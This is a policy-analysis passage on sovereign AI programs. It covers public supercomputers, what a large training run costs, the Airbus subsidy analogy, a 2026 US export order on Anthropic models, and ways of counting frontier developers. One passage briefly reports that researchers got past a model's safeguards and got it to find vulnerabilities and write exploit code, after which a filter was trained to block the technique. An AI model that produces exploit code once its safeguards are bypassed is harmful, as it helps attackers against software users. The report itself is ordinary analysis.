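Startups can instead apply for computing time through Sovereign AI, a British government fund. In the first three months, it received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year if it did nothing else. The fund doubled its offer in June 2026. Cosine, the company training a coding model on Isambard-AI, received 500,000 GPU-hours, and in return the fund got an option to join its next funding round (Tarre,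 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). Cosine's award is enough to run 57 GPUs continuously for a year.

### How long a large training run would take

Developers measure a training run's computing by counting arithmetic operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a useful example because lawmakers in California and elsewhere have used that number as a threshold for regulating models.

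Nvidia rates a B200 chip at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so large runs usually achieve about 40 percent of the rated speed. Meta, for instance, reported between 38 and 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 on as many as 16,000 H100s. Forty percent of the B200's rating is 0.9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. (Developers can go faster by doing some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic.)

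Ten thousand B200s would therefore perform 9 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 129 days. With 1,000 chips, about what each remaining team in South Korea's contest has, the same run would take three and a half years.

The next table repeats the calculation for other public computers, assuming that each GH200 performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and that a single team gets all the chips listed.

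| Computing | Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AIRR open-access award, spread over a year | 160 GH200s | About 50 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s | 18 months |
| South Korea's largest government cluster | 4,080 B200s | 10 months |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,750 GH200s | 9 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 GH200s | 4 months |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 chips, if equal to B200s | 13 days |

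Europe already owns a machine that could complete the final training run in four months, but its other users would have to give it up for that time. Before the final run, a developer also trains many smaller models to choose the data and the design. Hardware fails often too. Meta counted more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1. If experiments and failed runs used twice as much computing as the final run, a team with 10,000 B200s would need more than a year to finish, and the frontier would have advanced by then.

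### What Anthropic's figures add

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, because the figure applies only to "most" of the models.

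This is encouraging for supporters of public computing, because outsiders had assumed that Anthropic's models took much more computation. If they had been right, no public machine would come close. At the rate South Korea pays to rent B200s for its contest, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million, which is a lot for a research budget but which a medium-sized country could easily afford.

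However, the same number of operations can produce very different models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a new team without Anthropic's methods would get a weaker model from the same number of operations.

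Kaplan's data also show how much models can improve after the first stage of training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text at the end of that stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback, can produce gains like these. It requires well-designed tasks and people who know how to use them, which a supercomputing center doesn't supply.

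Finding better methods also takes computing. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $210 million run equals about two days of that spending. Much of the rest serves customers, but a large part goes to research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula in which research progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. By this formula, a public laboratory with as many good researchers as Anthropic but a tenth of the research computing would progress at about 35 percent of Anthropic's speed. To keep up, it would need six to seven times as much research labor. The exponents are rough guesses, but any similar formula puts a laboratory with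 few chips at a serious disadvantage.

A developer also needs chips to run its model after training it. British awards cover research and development, not a commercial service with millions of users. A company that trained a good model on Isambard-AI would have to rent chips elsewhere to run it for customers, and would need the revenue from them to pay for its next model.

### How good the publicly trained models are

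The best-known recent example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. They trained it on the Alps supercomputer, using up to 4,096 chips at a time, and published the weights, the training methods and the means to rebuild the training data. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of 10²⁶.

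In its developers' tests, the larger Apertus roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on general language understanding but was weaker at mathematics and programming. Llama 3.1 70B was fourteen months old by then and had not been the best model even when new. On the same day, Meta had released a version with 405 billion parameters, trained with about six times as much computing as Apertus. Apertus was therefore well over a year behind the leaders.

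BLOOM, an earlier public model, came closer in size. An international group of researchers trained it in 2022 on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. It had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then two years old. Training took 384 chips for less than four months, which a research center could spare. Since then, the computing used by leading developers has grown much faster than the amount public centers give to any one project.

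Public AI lists other models from publicly funded laboratories, including Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra, and says that such models "are not actually being used". It attributes this to bureaucracy, legal caution, a lack of risk capital and a shortage of people who can turn a model into a product, none of which more chips would fix.

That criticism is a little unfair to Apertus, which is also a research tool and doesn't have to beat the leading models to be useful for research. A scientist studying how training data shapes a model's answers can trace an answer from Apertus back to the texts behind it. She can't do this with Claude or GPT, because their developers keep the training data secret.

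### Mostly a research program

Governments often present these programs as a way to open up AI development. The National Science Foundation wants NAIRR to create "practical pathways" for startups and small businesses to participate in a competitive AI industry. Sovereign AI says some of its British applicants are building frontier models.

The awards seem aimed more at research. NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. One of its goals is to advance the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, and OpenAI promised the pilot up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects. Britain favored AI for science, including fusion, materials and medicine, in its 2026 open-access round. British startups requested 67 million GPU-hours in total, enough for about one run of 10²⁶ operations, but that total was spread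 across more than 200 applicants.

Small computing awards suit safety research. A team studying why a model deceives its users can learn a great deal from an existing open-weight model and a few dozen chips. Giving public computing to such teams may help safety research more than using it to add another frontier competitor, since existing frontier developers can use the teams' results.

Public computing can still help a company get started, as it helped Mistral and Silo AI. It also gives researchers experience with large machines, and a developer may later hire them for that experience. These programs probably increase the number of small and second-tier developers, but so far they haven't produced a frontier developer.

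A government could change this by giving one team a whole supercomputer for a year. But it would have to choose the team, as South Korea is doing, and choose again for the next model.

### One laboratory for several countries

Public AI instead calls for mid-sized countries to pool their efforts. Its proposed Public AI Company would combine national organizations, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain and RIKEN in Japan. They would share computing, train the large base models together and sell them through one service. Each country would then adapt the models to its own languages and run them in its own data centers.

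The plan starts with four laboratories rather than twenty. The company would first build demand for existing open models, because Public AI thinks the world already has enough good ones and that a $2 billion frontier model is a poor first product. This order makes financial sense, since customers could help pay for later models, but it means the company would not be a frontier developer for some years.

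Public AI uses the example of Airbus, which European governments created when their separate aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing. Britain made the wings, Germany the fuselages and Spain the tail sections. The example supports pooling money and customers, but dividing up the work is harder in AI. Wings can be built in one country and shipped to another, but a large training run works best on chips in one place, so one country would get the main data center. An aircraft design can also sell for decades, while a model may lead for only a few months, so governments that spend a year arguing over who hosts the chips would lose more than Airbus did from the same delay. Public AI acknowledges this danger and says the company must act as fast as a single laboratory, but its member governments would all have a stake in its decisions.

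The existing public machines would not be enough. JUPITER, Alps, Isambard-AI and the South Korean government's chips together equal about 61,000 H100s. If their owners gave all of them to the new laboratory, it would have about a tenth of the computing power SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. The gigafactories could change this. Seven sites with 100,000 B200-class chips each would equal about 1.6 million H100s, nearly as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But they won't open before 2028, and most of the money still has to come from private investors, who will want paying customers.

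García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* for a more modest kind of pooling, with EuroHPC as a partial precedent. They want countries outside the United States and China to share enough computing to keep essential services running if a foreign supplier cuts them off. This would give those countries time to negotiate, though they would still be dependent. Existing public computers are much better suited to this than to competing for the best model, because running an open-weight model for hospitals and tax offices takes far fewer chips than developing a frontier model.

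## How one state's backing or denial of access prompts others to enter

A government may back a domestic developer because it fears losing its foreign supplier or because another government is subsidizing a developer. Economists worked out the logic of competing subsidies in the 1980s, using aircraft makers as their example.

### A subsidy game with two aircraft makers

In *Is Free Trade Passé?*, Krugman (1987) imagined that Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe could each build a 150-seat plane, but the world market had room for only one of them. A company that builds the plane alone earns 100, but if both build it, each loses 5. All the customers live elsewhere, so a country's gain is its company's profit minus any subsidy. Boeing has a head start, so without subsidies it builds the plane and Airbus stays out.

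Now suppose that Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 for building the plane, before Boeing has committed to building. Airbus will earn 5 even if Boeing builds too, so it goes ahead whatever Boeing does. Boeing would then lose money by building, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, and Europe is 100 better off after paying the subsidy.

If both governments promise 10, both companies build. Each company makes 5, including the 10 its government paid, so each country loses 5 overall. The last column of the table adds a security value of 8 for any country with its own producer, because it depends less on the other country.

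| Governments that subsidize | Companies that build | Gain for America / Europe | Gain with a security value of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Boeing | 100 / 0 | 108 / 0 |
| Europe only | Airbus | 0 / 100 | 0 / 108 |
| America only | Boeing | 100 / 0 | 108 / 0 |
| Both | Both | −5 / −5 | 3 / 3 |

A government that cares only about profit has no reason to follow a rival that has already promised a subsidy. Europe would lose 5 by entering against a subsidized Boeing and nothing by staying out, so the American subsidy should deter it. But if Europe also values having its own producer at 8 for security reasons, it gains 3 by entering. It should enter whenever that value exceeds 5. If both governments value having their own producer that highly, each enters whatever the other does, and the world has two producers instead of one.

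A foreign subsidy can still lead to entry if it raises this security value. A country may worry more about relying on a foreign company once that company has close ties to its home government.

### What happened to Airbus and Boeing

In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the full cost of developing the first Airbus, the A300, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Baldwin and Krugman's *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (1988) studies the A300's competition with Boeing's 767 and explains that Airbus could borrow money it would have to repay only if it made a profit.

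Boeing entered the market despite this support. Airbus delivered its first A300 in 1974 but did not sell many until 1979. A300 deliveries reached 46 in 1982, the year Boeing delivered its first twenty 767s. The next year, Airbus delivered 21 A300s and Boeing delivered 55 of its 767s.

European support added a producer, Airbus. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed had lost so much money competing with each other that Lockheed left the civilian aircraft market and McDonnell Douglas nearly stopped making wide-bodied planes. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that without Airbus, Boeing would have had a near-monopoly on wide-bodied planes.

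Krugman's game leaves out customers at home, who gain when a second producer's entry lowers prices. Baldwin and Krugman reasoned that airlines outside Europe and America clearly gained from Airbus. America gained while the A300 had no close competitor but lost once Boeing sold the 767 abroad. Europe could have gained or lost overall, but any gain would have come from cheaper planes rather than from profits taken from Boeing.

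AI resembles this history more than the original game. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already at the frontier, so a new subsidy elsewhere comes too late to keep them out. It can only add a competitor, whose losses taxpayers may have to cover for a long time. Airbus had consistently lost money when Baldwin and Krugman wrote, 18 years after its founding. It also needed more than money, since Works in Progress credits its eventual success mainly to the attention it paid to what airlines wanted.

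### Putting a price on being cut off

The security value of 8 in the game was arbitrary. A government could estimate its own by multiplying the chance that it will lose access to foreign AI by the damage this would do. It should back a developer if the result is higher than the program's net cost, which is government spending minus the revenue and other benefits it gets back.

The numbers in this example are invented. A national developer costs $10 billion over five years and brings back $4 billion, for a net cost of $6 billion. Losing access to foreign models during those years would do $40 billion of damage, all of which the national developer could prevent.

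If a cutoff would cause $40 billion in damage and a national program that could prevent all of it costs $6 billion, the program is worth funding only if officials see more than a 15 percent chance of a cutoff. The expected damage is $2 billion at a 5 percent chance and $8 billion at a 20 percent chance. If the national model is weak and can prevent only half of the damage, the break-even chance doubles to 30 percent.

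The government may also have a cheaper option. Suppose it can spend $1 billion to run a free open-weight model on its own computers, which would prevent half the damage from a cutoff. At a 20 percent chance of a cutoff, this avoids $4 billion of expected damage, for a net gain of $3 billion, compared with $2 billion for the national developer. Backing the developer as well would avoid at most another $4 billion, which is less than it costs. A government that takes the risk of a cutoff seriously can therefore still decide to buy computers rather than back a developer.

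This option depends on companies continuing to release good open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, reports that Meta considers its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signaled a similar move away from openness. If releases stopped, governments could keep using the copies they have, but those would fall further behind each year, making a national developer more valuable.

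### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few organizations an early version of its Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the first participants were all American, which frustrated foreign diplomats. Shamir (2026) notes in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the European Union got access about two months after the first participants.

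Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

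Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

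Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that recalling a model over such a narrow flaw would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, old model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others could check it.

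The order was the first in which the Commerce Department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On June 26 a second letter exempted approved organizations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. It applied only to Mythos 5, and Fortune (2026) reported that it mentioned no change for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

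Shamir thinks the government may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for everybody and used export law because it was available. But people abroad mostly saw the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

The episode gave foreign governments good evidence that a cutoff could happen. It took one letter, came without warning and applied to allies as well as adversaries. But it did little damage. Shamir points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable to Fable 5, was still available, and that open-weight models were only months behind. Suppose, for illustration, that an 18-day cutoff costs a country $1 billion. Even a certain repeat would not justify a program with a net cost of $6 billion. The June order would justify backing a developer only if the government expected a longer cutoff, or one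 that covered every leading American model.

### What other governments did

European politicians reacted angrily. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, called the order "another wake-up call", and the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The EU opened bidding for its AI gigafactories in July, and European public funds invested in Mistral in September, but both steps continued earlier policies.

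South Korea's frontier project was the largest new commitment after the order. The country's contest for national models was already a year old in June. A science ministry official said that some people had doubted the contest because good foreign models were available, but that the export controls had made the mood more positive, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*. But when officials explained the frontier project in the autumn, they emphasized the Mythos preview in April and the need to pool chips.

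The main programs in Canada, Britain, Japan and the Gulf all began before the American order. Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion for AI computing, and the government later offered the developer Cohere up to C$240 million. In a November 2025 white paper cited by Chatham House, the Canadian government was already concerned with data sovereignty. Britain's Sovereign AI fund doubled its computing offer in June 2026, but heavy demand from startups would explain the increase even without the order.

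In December 2025 Japanese news reports described a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a new company that would train a much larger model than the ones GENIAC supports. Abu Dhabi has budgeted $3.54 billion for a government cloud that runs on Oracle's systems and Nvidia's chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

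| Place | Program | Before or after June 12 | Public money | Aimed at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI gigafactories | Planned before, with bidding from July | About €1 billion committed when bidding opened | Provides computing, not a developer |
| France and the EU | September investment in Mistral | After, but support began in 2023 | Undisclosed part of €3 billion | Yes, from far behind |
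| Canada | Computing program and support for Cohere | Before | C$2 billion, plus up to C$240 million | No, mainly research and business AI |
| United Kingdom | Research computing and the Sovereign AI fund | Before | More than £1 billion promised for computing | Mostly research and startups |
| Japan | GENIAC | Before | Yes | Mostly no |
| Japan | New company for a large model | Before | About 1 trillion yen planned | Yes |
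| South Korea | Contest for national models | Before | About $350 million | Yes, 95 percent of the best models |
| South Korea | Frontier project | After | 4.6 trillion won in the 2027 budget | Close to the best Chinese open models |
| The Gulf | HUMAIN, Stargate UAE and Abu Dhabi's cloud | Before | Yes, including $3.54 billion for the cloud | Mostly computing |

Kerry saw similar anger as acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for a "European internet", and distrust of American technology lasted for years. Yet Europe still depends heavily on American cloud and software providers. This is a reason to judge the effect of the June order by budgets rather than speeches.

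### Counting the projects

Kerry, writing for the Brookings Institution on July 1, put the total at about 46 countries and 135 government-funded projects. The closest published count is CNAS's index, which consensusdrift says contained 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions as of January 2026. The gap between 46 countries and 56 jurisdictions may come partly from how the two sources count regional bodies such as the EU.

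Both figures are now out of date. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by the end of June. A project can be very small, since CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets the minimum public contribution for a model or dataset at $250,000 where the budget is published.

Governments started 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, so the busiest period came before both the Mythos preview and the June order. The data end less than three weeks after the order, which is too soon to measure its effect.

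### Which trigger has the best evidence

Fear of losing access is the best-supported motive for entry. CNAS reports that the number of government-backed models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, and that countries train them because they worry about being cut off from foreign providers. The June order probably strengthened this fear, but governments already had it. In February, CNAS (2026) described countries hedging against the chance that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. In April, CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) mentioned fears of American "kill switches", though it suggested they might be overblown.

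A jump in AI capability can also prompt governments to act. CNAS found only one sovereign AI project in January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the number has since grown following rapid progress in AI. The Mythos preview is the clearest recent case because Korean officials cited it. But Anthropic withheld the model from most of the world, so it is hard to tell how far officials were alarmed by its capabilities and how far by their lack of access. Korea might have felt less need for its own model if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April.

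Companies that sell chips and cloud services have promoted sovereign AI for years. In February 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit of governments in Dubai that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence. Nvidia now supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index. Among American cloud companies, Amazon launched a European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, and Microsoft offers governments systems that run without an internet connection, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*.

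A government that had decided to build a data center for its own reasons would probably buy Nvidia's chips anyway, so Nvidia's large share does not prove that its salespeople persuaded anyone. Vendors seem more likely to influence what governments buy. They earn more when a government builds a data center than when it downloads a free model, and infrastructure made up 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026.

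The evidence that foreign subsidies prompt other states to enter is the weakest. CNAS lists security, economic growth, culture and autonomy as governments' reasons for pursuing sovereign AI, but not matching other governments' spending. The leading American developers also grew mainly on private money, so until recently there was no large American subsidy to match. This is consistent with the aircraft game, in which a rival's subsidy discourages a country from entering unless it also wants its own producer for security.

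### Why the frontier has hardly changed

Most of these projects will never produce a frontier developer. By June 2026, 21 were training models from scratch, and CNAS says all such models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. Most other model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model. Of the 25 that name their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama.

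Money is the main obstacle. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of the public investment that CNAS could find, and nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the United Arab Emirates and Japan. Other countries rarely report more than a few hundred million dollars. The ten countries that joined the index in the first half of 2026 include Nepal, Ghana and Papua New Guinea, which have good reason to want AI in local languages but could not pay for a frontier model.

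Many of these projects are less sovereign than their name suggests because they rely on American technology. CNAS argues that a national data center only moves a country's dependence from American cloud services to American chips. Such a data center would have helped in June, because a government could have kept running its own model on it, but it would help less if the United States stopped selling chips.

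A model far from the frontier can still be useful, although Brookings warns that sovereign systems may cost too much and perform worse than foreign ones. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, the public Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model outperformed Meta's Llama Scout. This gave Ticino a tool it controls but did not change the number of frontier developers.

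CNAS's index leaves out China, which may be the most important case of a state entering in reaction to another. Chinese developers come closer to the American leaders than anyone else, and the Chinese government has put large sums into chips and AI while the United States has restricted chip sales. But DeepSeek became a leading developer before it took any outside investment, so the government's reaction can't explain all of China's progress.

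Outside China, the South Korean and Japanese plans are the most likely to add a developer near the frontier, but it is too early to judge them. Airbus also achieved little in its first nine years. But because AI models become outdated much faster than aircraft, South Korea and Japan would have to keep paying for new ones for years, even if American models remain available and the fear of losing access to them fades.

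## How many frontier developers there are and how much is due to states

By measures taken during 2026, the world has three or eight frontier developers, depending on the definition, and 47 organizations that develop language models of some kind. Whether South Korea or Japan ever adds a frontier developer therefore depends partly on which definition is used.

### From 47 developers to three

The loosest measure includes every organization that develops language models. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, this number rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number of active models grew faster, from 22 to 453, so the average per developer rose from two or three to nearly ten.

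The OECD also counts the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model performs at least as well for a lower price. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, four times the median, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. It would still qualify, because no model scores higher. A much weaker model also qualifies if every better one costs more.

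The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years. In June 2025, the OECD's *Developments in artificial intelligence markets* (2025) described five or six developers taking turns there, with about ten others close behind. This count is a good measure of competition for customers but a weaker measure of how many companies are competing to build the most capable AI, since a developer can reach the frontier by cutting its price.

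Regulators often use training computation instead, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train. They came from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. DeepSeek is not on the list, although it was already a leading developer, apparently because it trained its models with less computation. Many of the figures are rough. When Epoch AI estimated computation from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

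More developers also pass a fixed threshold every year. Each remaining team in South Korea's contest has about 1,000 B200 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in 129 days. All three teams could therefore pass the threshold within one round of the contest, although none is near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. If the threshold rises with the largest training run, they expect only about 15 models a year to qualify. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also uses a moving standard, under which a model is "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training computation when it came out.

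### What the law counts

California's AI safety law sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company above that threshold is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. xAI expected revenue of only about $500 million in 2025, but it is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue also counts, so it can no longer fall below the revenue threshold.

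New York's law uses the same threshold from January 1, 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The state began registering large developers in November, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the announcement names any company. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the companies that have done so may be the best substitute for an official list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated theirs as legal deadlines approached. These are also the five developers whose computing Epoch AI tracks. But a company can publish a framework voluntarily, so five is only a guess at how many developers the laws cover.

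The legal threshold could miss a very capable developer, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it. Anthropic may still qualify, because one larger model is enough, but an equally efficient company without such a model would not. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, according to 凤凰网, although its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other companies. If the revenue test stayed, the lower threshold would not cover a startup as small as Motif.

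From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer qualifies. Training computation is hard for outsiders to verify. They greatly overestimated Anthropic's, for example, until the company published its figures.

### Distance from the best model

A cutoff based on the best model's score is closest to the everyday meaning of "frontier". The next table uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and assumes that Moonshot's best score did not change between the two dates.

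| | October 27, 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best score | 58 | 65 |
| OpenAI's best score | 57 | 62 |
| Google's best score | 50 | 61 |
| Moonshot's best score | 46 | 46 |
| Developers with at least 90 percent of the top score | 2 | 3 |
| Developers with at least 75 percent of the top score | 4 | 3 |

In a month, the stricter count rose from two to three and the looser one fell from four to three, although no company had started or closed. Google released a better model, and Moonshot fell below 75 percent only because the leaders improved. (Meta and SpaceXAI are not in the table and could add to some of these counts.)

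The number of frontier developers depends as much on the choice of tests as on the cutoff. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The best open-weight developer would have passed a 90 percent cutoff under the old tests but fails it under the new ones.

Other rankings have other leaders. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had Google first in the week of November 16, Meta fourth and no Chinese model in its overall top 20, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). But only 39 points separated Google's leading model, with 1,527, from Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means voters would prefer Google's answer about 56 percent of the time. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and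 colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each led one of these three rankings in November, so all three belong in any reasonable count.

No single date has data for every measure. The closest available dates give these counts.

| Measure | Date | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Develops a language model | April 2026 | 47 |
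| Has trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations | Mid-2025 | 12, and probably more since |
| Is on the OECD's price-performance frontier | April 2026 | 8 |
| Has at least 40 percent of the top index score | Late November 2026 | At least 7 |
| Is a large frontier developer under California or New York law | November 2026 | Perhaps 5 |
| Has at least 90 percent of the top index score | Late November 2026 | At least 3 |

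Mistral is just inside the 40 percent cutoff, with 26 points against the top score of 65. If the cutoff were half of the top score, Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu would drop out. An agreement to slow the race would mainly need to include the developers in the last row, but a rule to prevent the misuse of any dangerous model would have to cover many more.

### Twenty developers and two countries

A simple count of developers gives small and large ones equal weight. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index gives more weight to larger ones, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of equal-sized developers. Akimitsu reports the index for developers, usage and countries. The 2025 figure for countries is calculated from his model counts.

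| What the shares measure | Period | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's share of models released | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Each provider's share of usage on OpenRouter | July 20, 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Each country's share of models released | 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Each country's share of models released | 2025 | About 4,100 | 2.4 |
| Each country's share of models released | January–July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

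The same industry can have 20 effective developers and only about two effective countries, so competition between companies can be intense even when almost every company answers to one of two governments. If there were 20 equal developers, ten in the United States and ten in China, each developer would have a 5 percent share, and the index by developer would be 20 × 5² = 500. Each country would have a 50 percent share, and the index by country would be 2 × 50² = 5,000.

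The figure of 20 does not mean that 20 companies lead the field. Akimitsu's data include 164 models for 2025 alone, while Epoch AI found only 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations through mid-2025. Epoch AI's wider database includes models that meet other criteria, such as being widely cited or costing more than $1 million to develop. In a count of releases, a modest research model counts as much as the best Claude model, and a developer that releases ten small models counts ten times as much as one that releases a single large model.

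The usage figure covers only OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and attracts software developers who like to switch between them. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI does not appear in the data. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of OpenRouter's usage in July. If one company had half of the whole market, its share alone would put the index at 2,500, more than twice Akimitsu's figure. He also leaves the smallest providers' shares out of the sum, which makes the effective number slightly too high.

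The 2026 index for countries, 5,539, is based on only 23 models. A split of 16 models from one country, 6 from a second and 1 from a third would produce it. If three of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would be 4,745. The rise since 2023 is probably real, because the 2025 figure, based on 164 models, was already much higher than the 2023 figure. But the latest jump could easily shrink once the year is complete.

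### How to estimate what a state changed

A state's effect on the number of frontier developers is the difference between how many exist with its support and how many would exist without it. Nobody can observe the second number, but four facts about each developer help to estimate it: when it started, when support arrived, what share of its resources the state supplied, and how well similar companies did without that support.

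Timing is the easiest to check. Support that arrived after a developer had reached the frontier can't explain how it got there, though it may help explain why it stayed. The state's share of resources shows how large the effect could plausibly be, but a large share doesn't prove a large effect. A state may pay half the cost of a model that private investors would have funded anyway. Even a twentieth of the cost may save a company if the state pays it when nobody else will.

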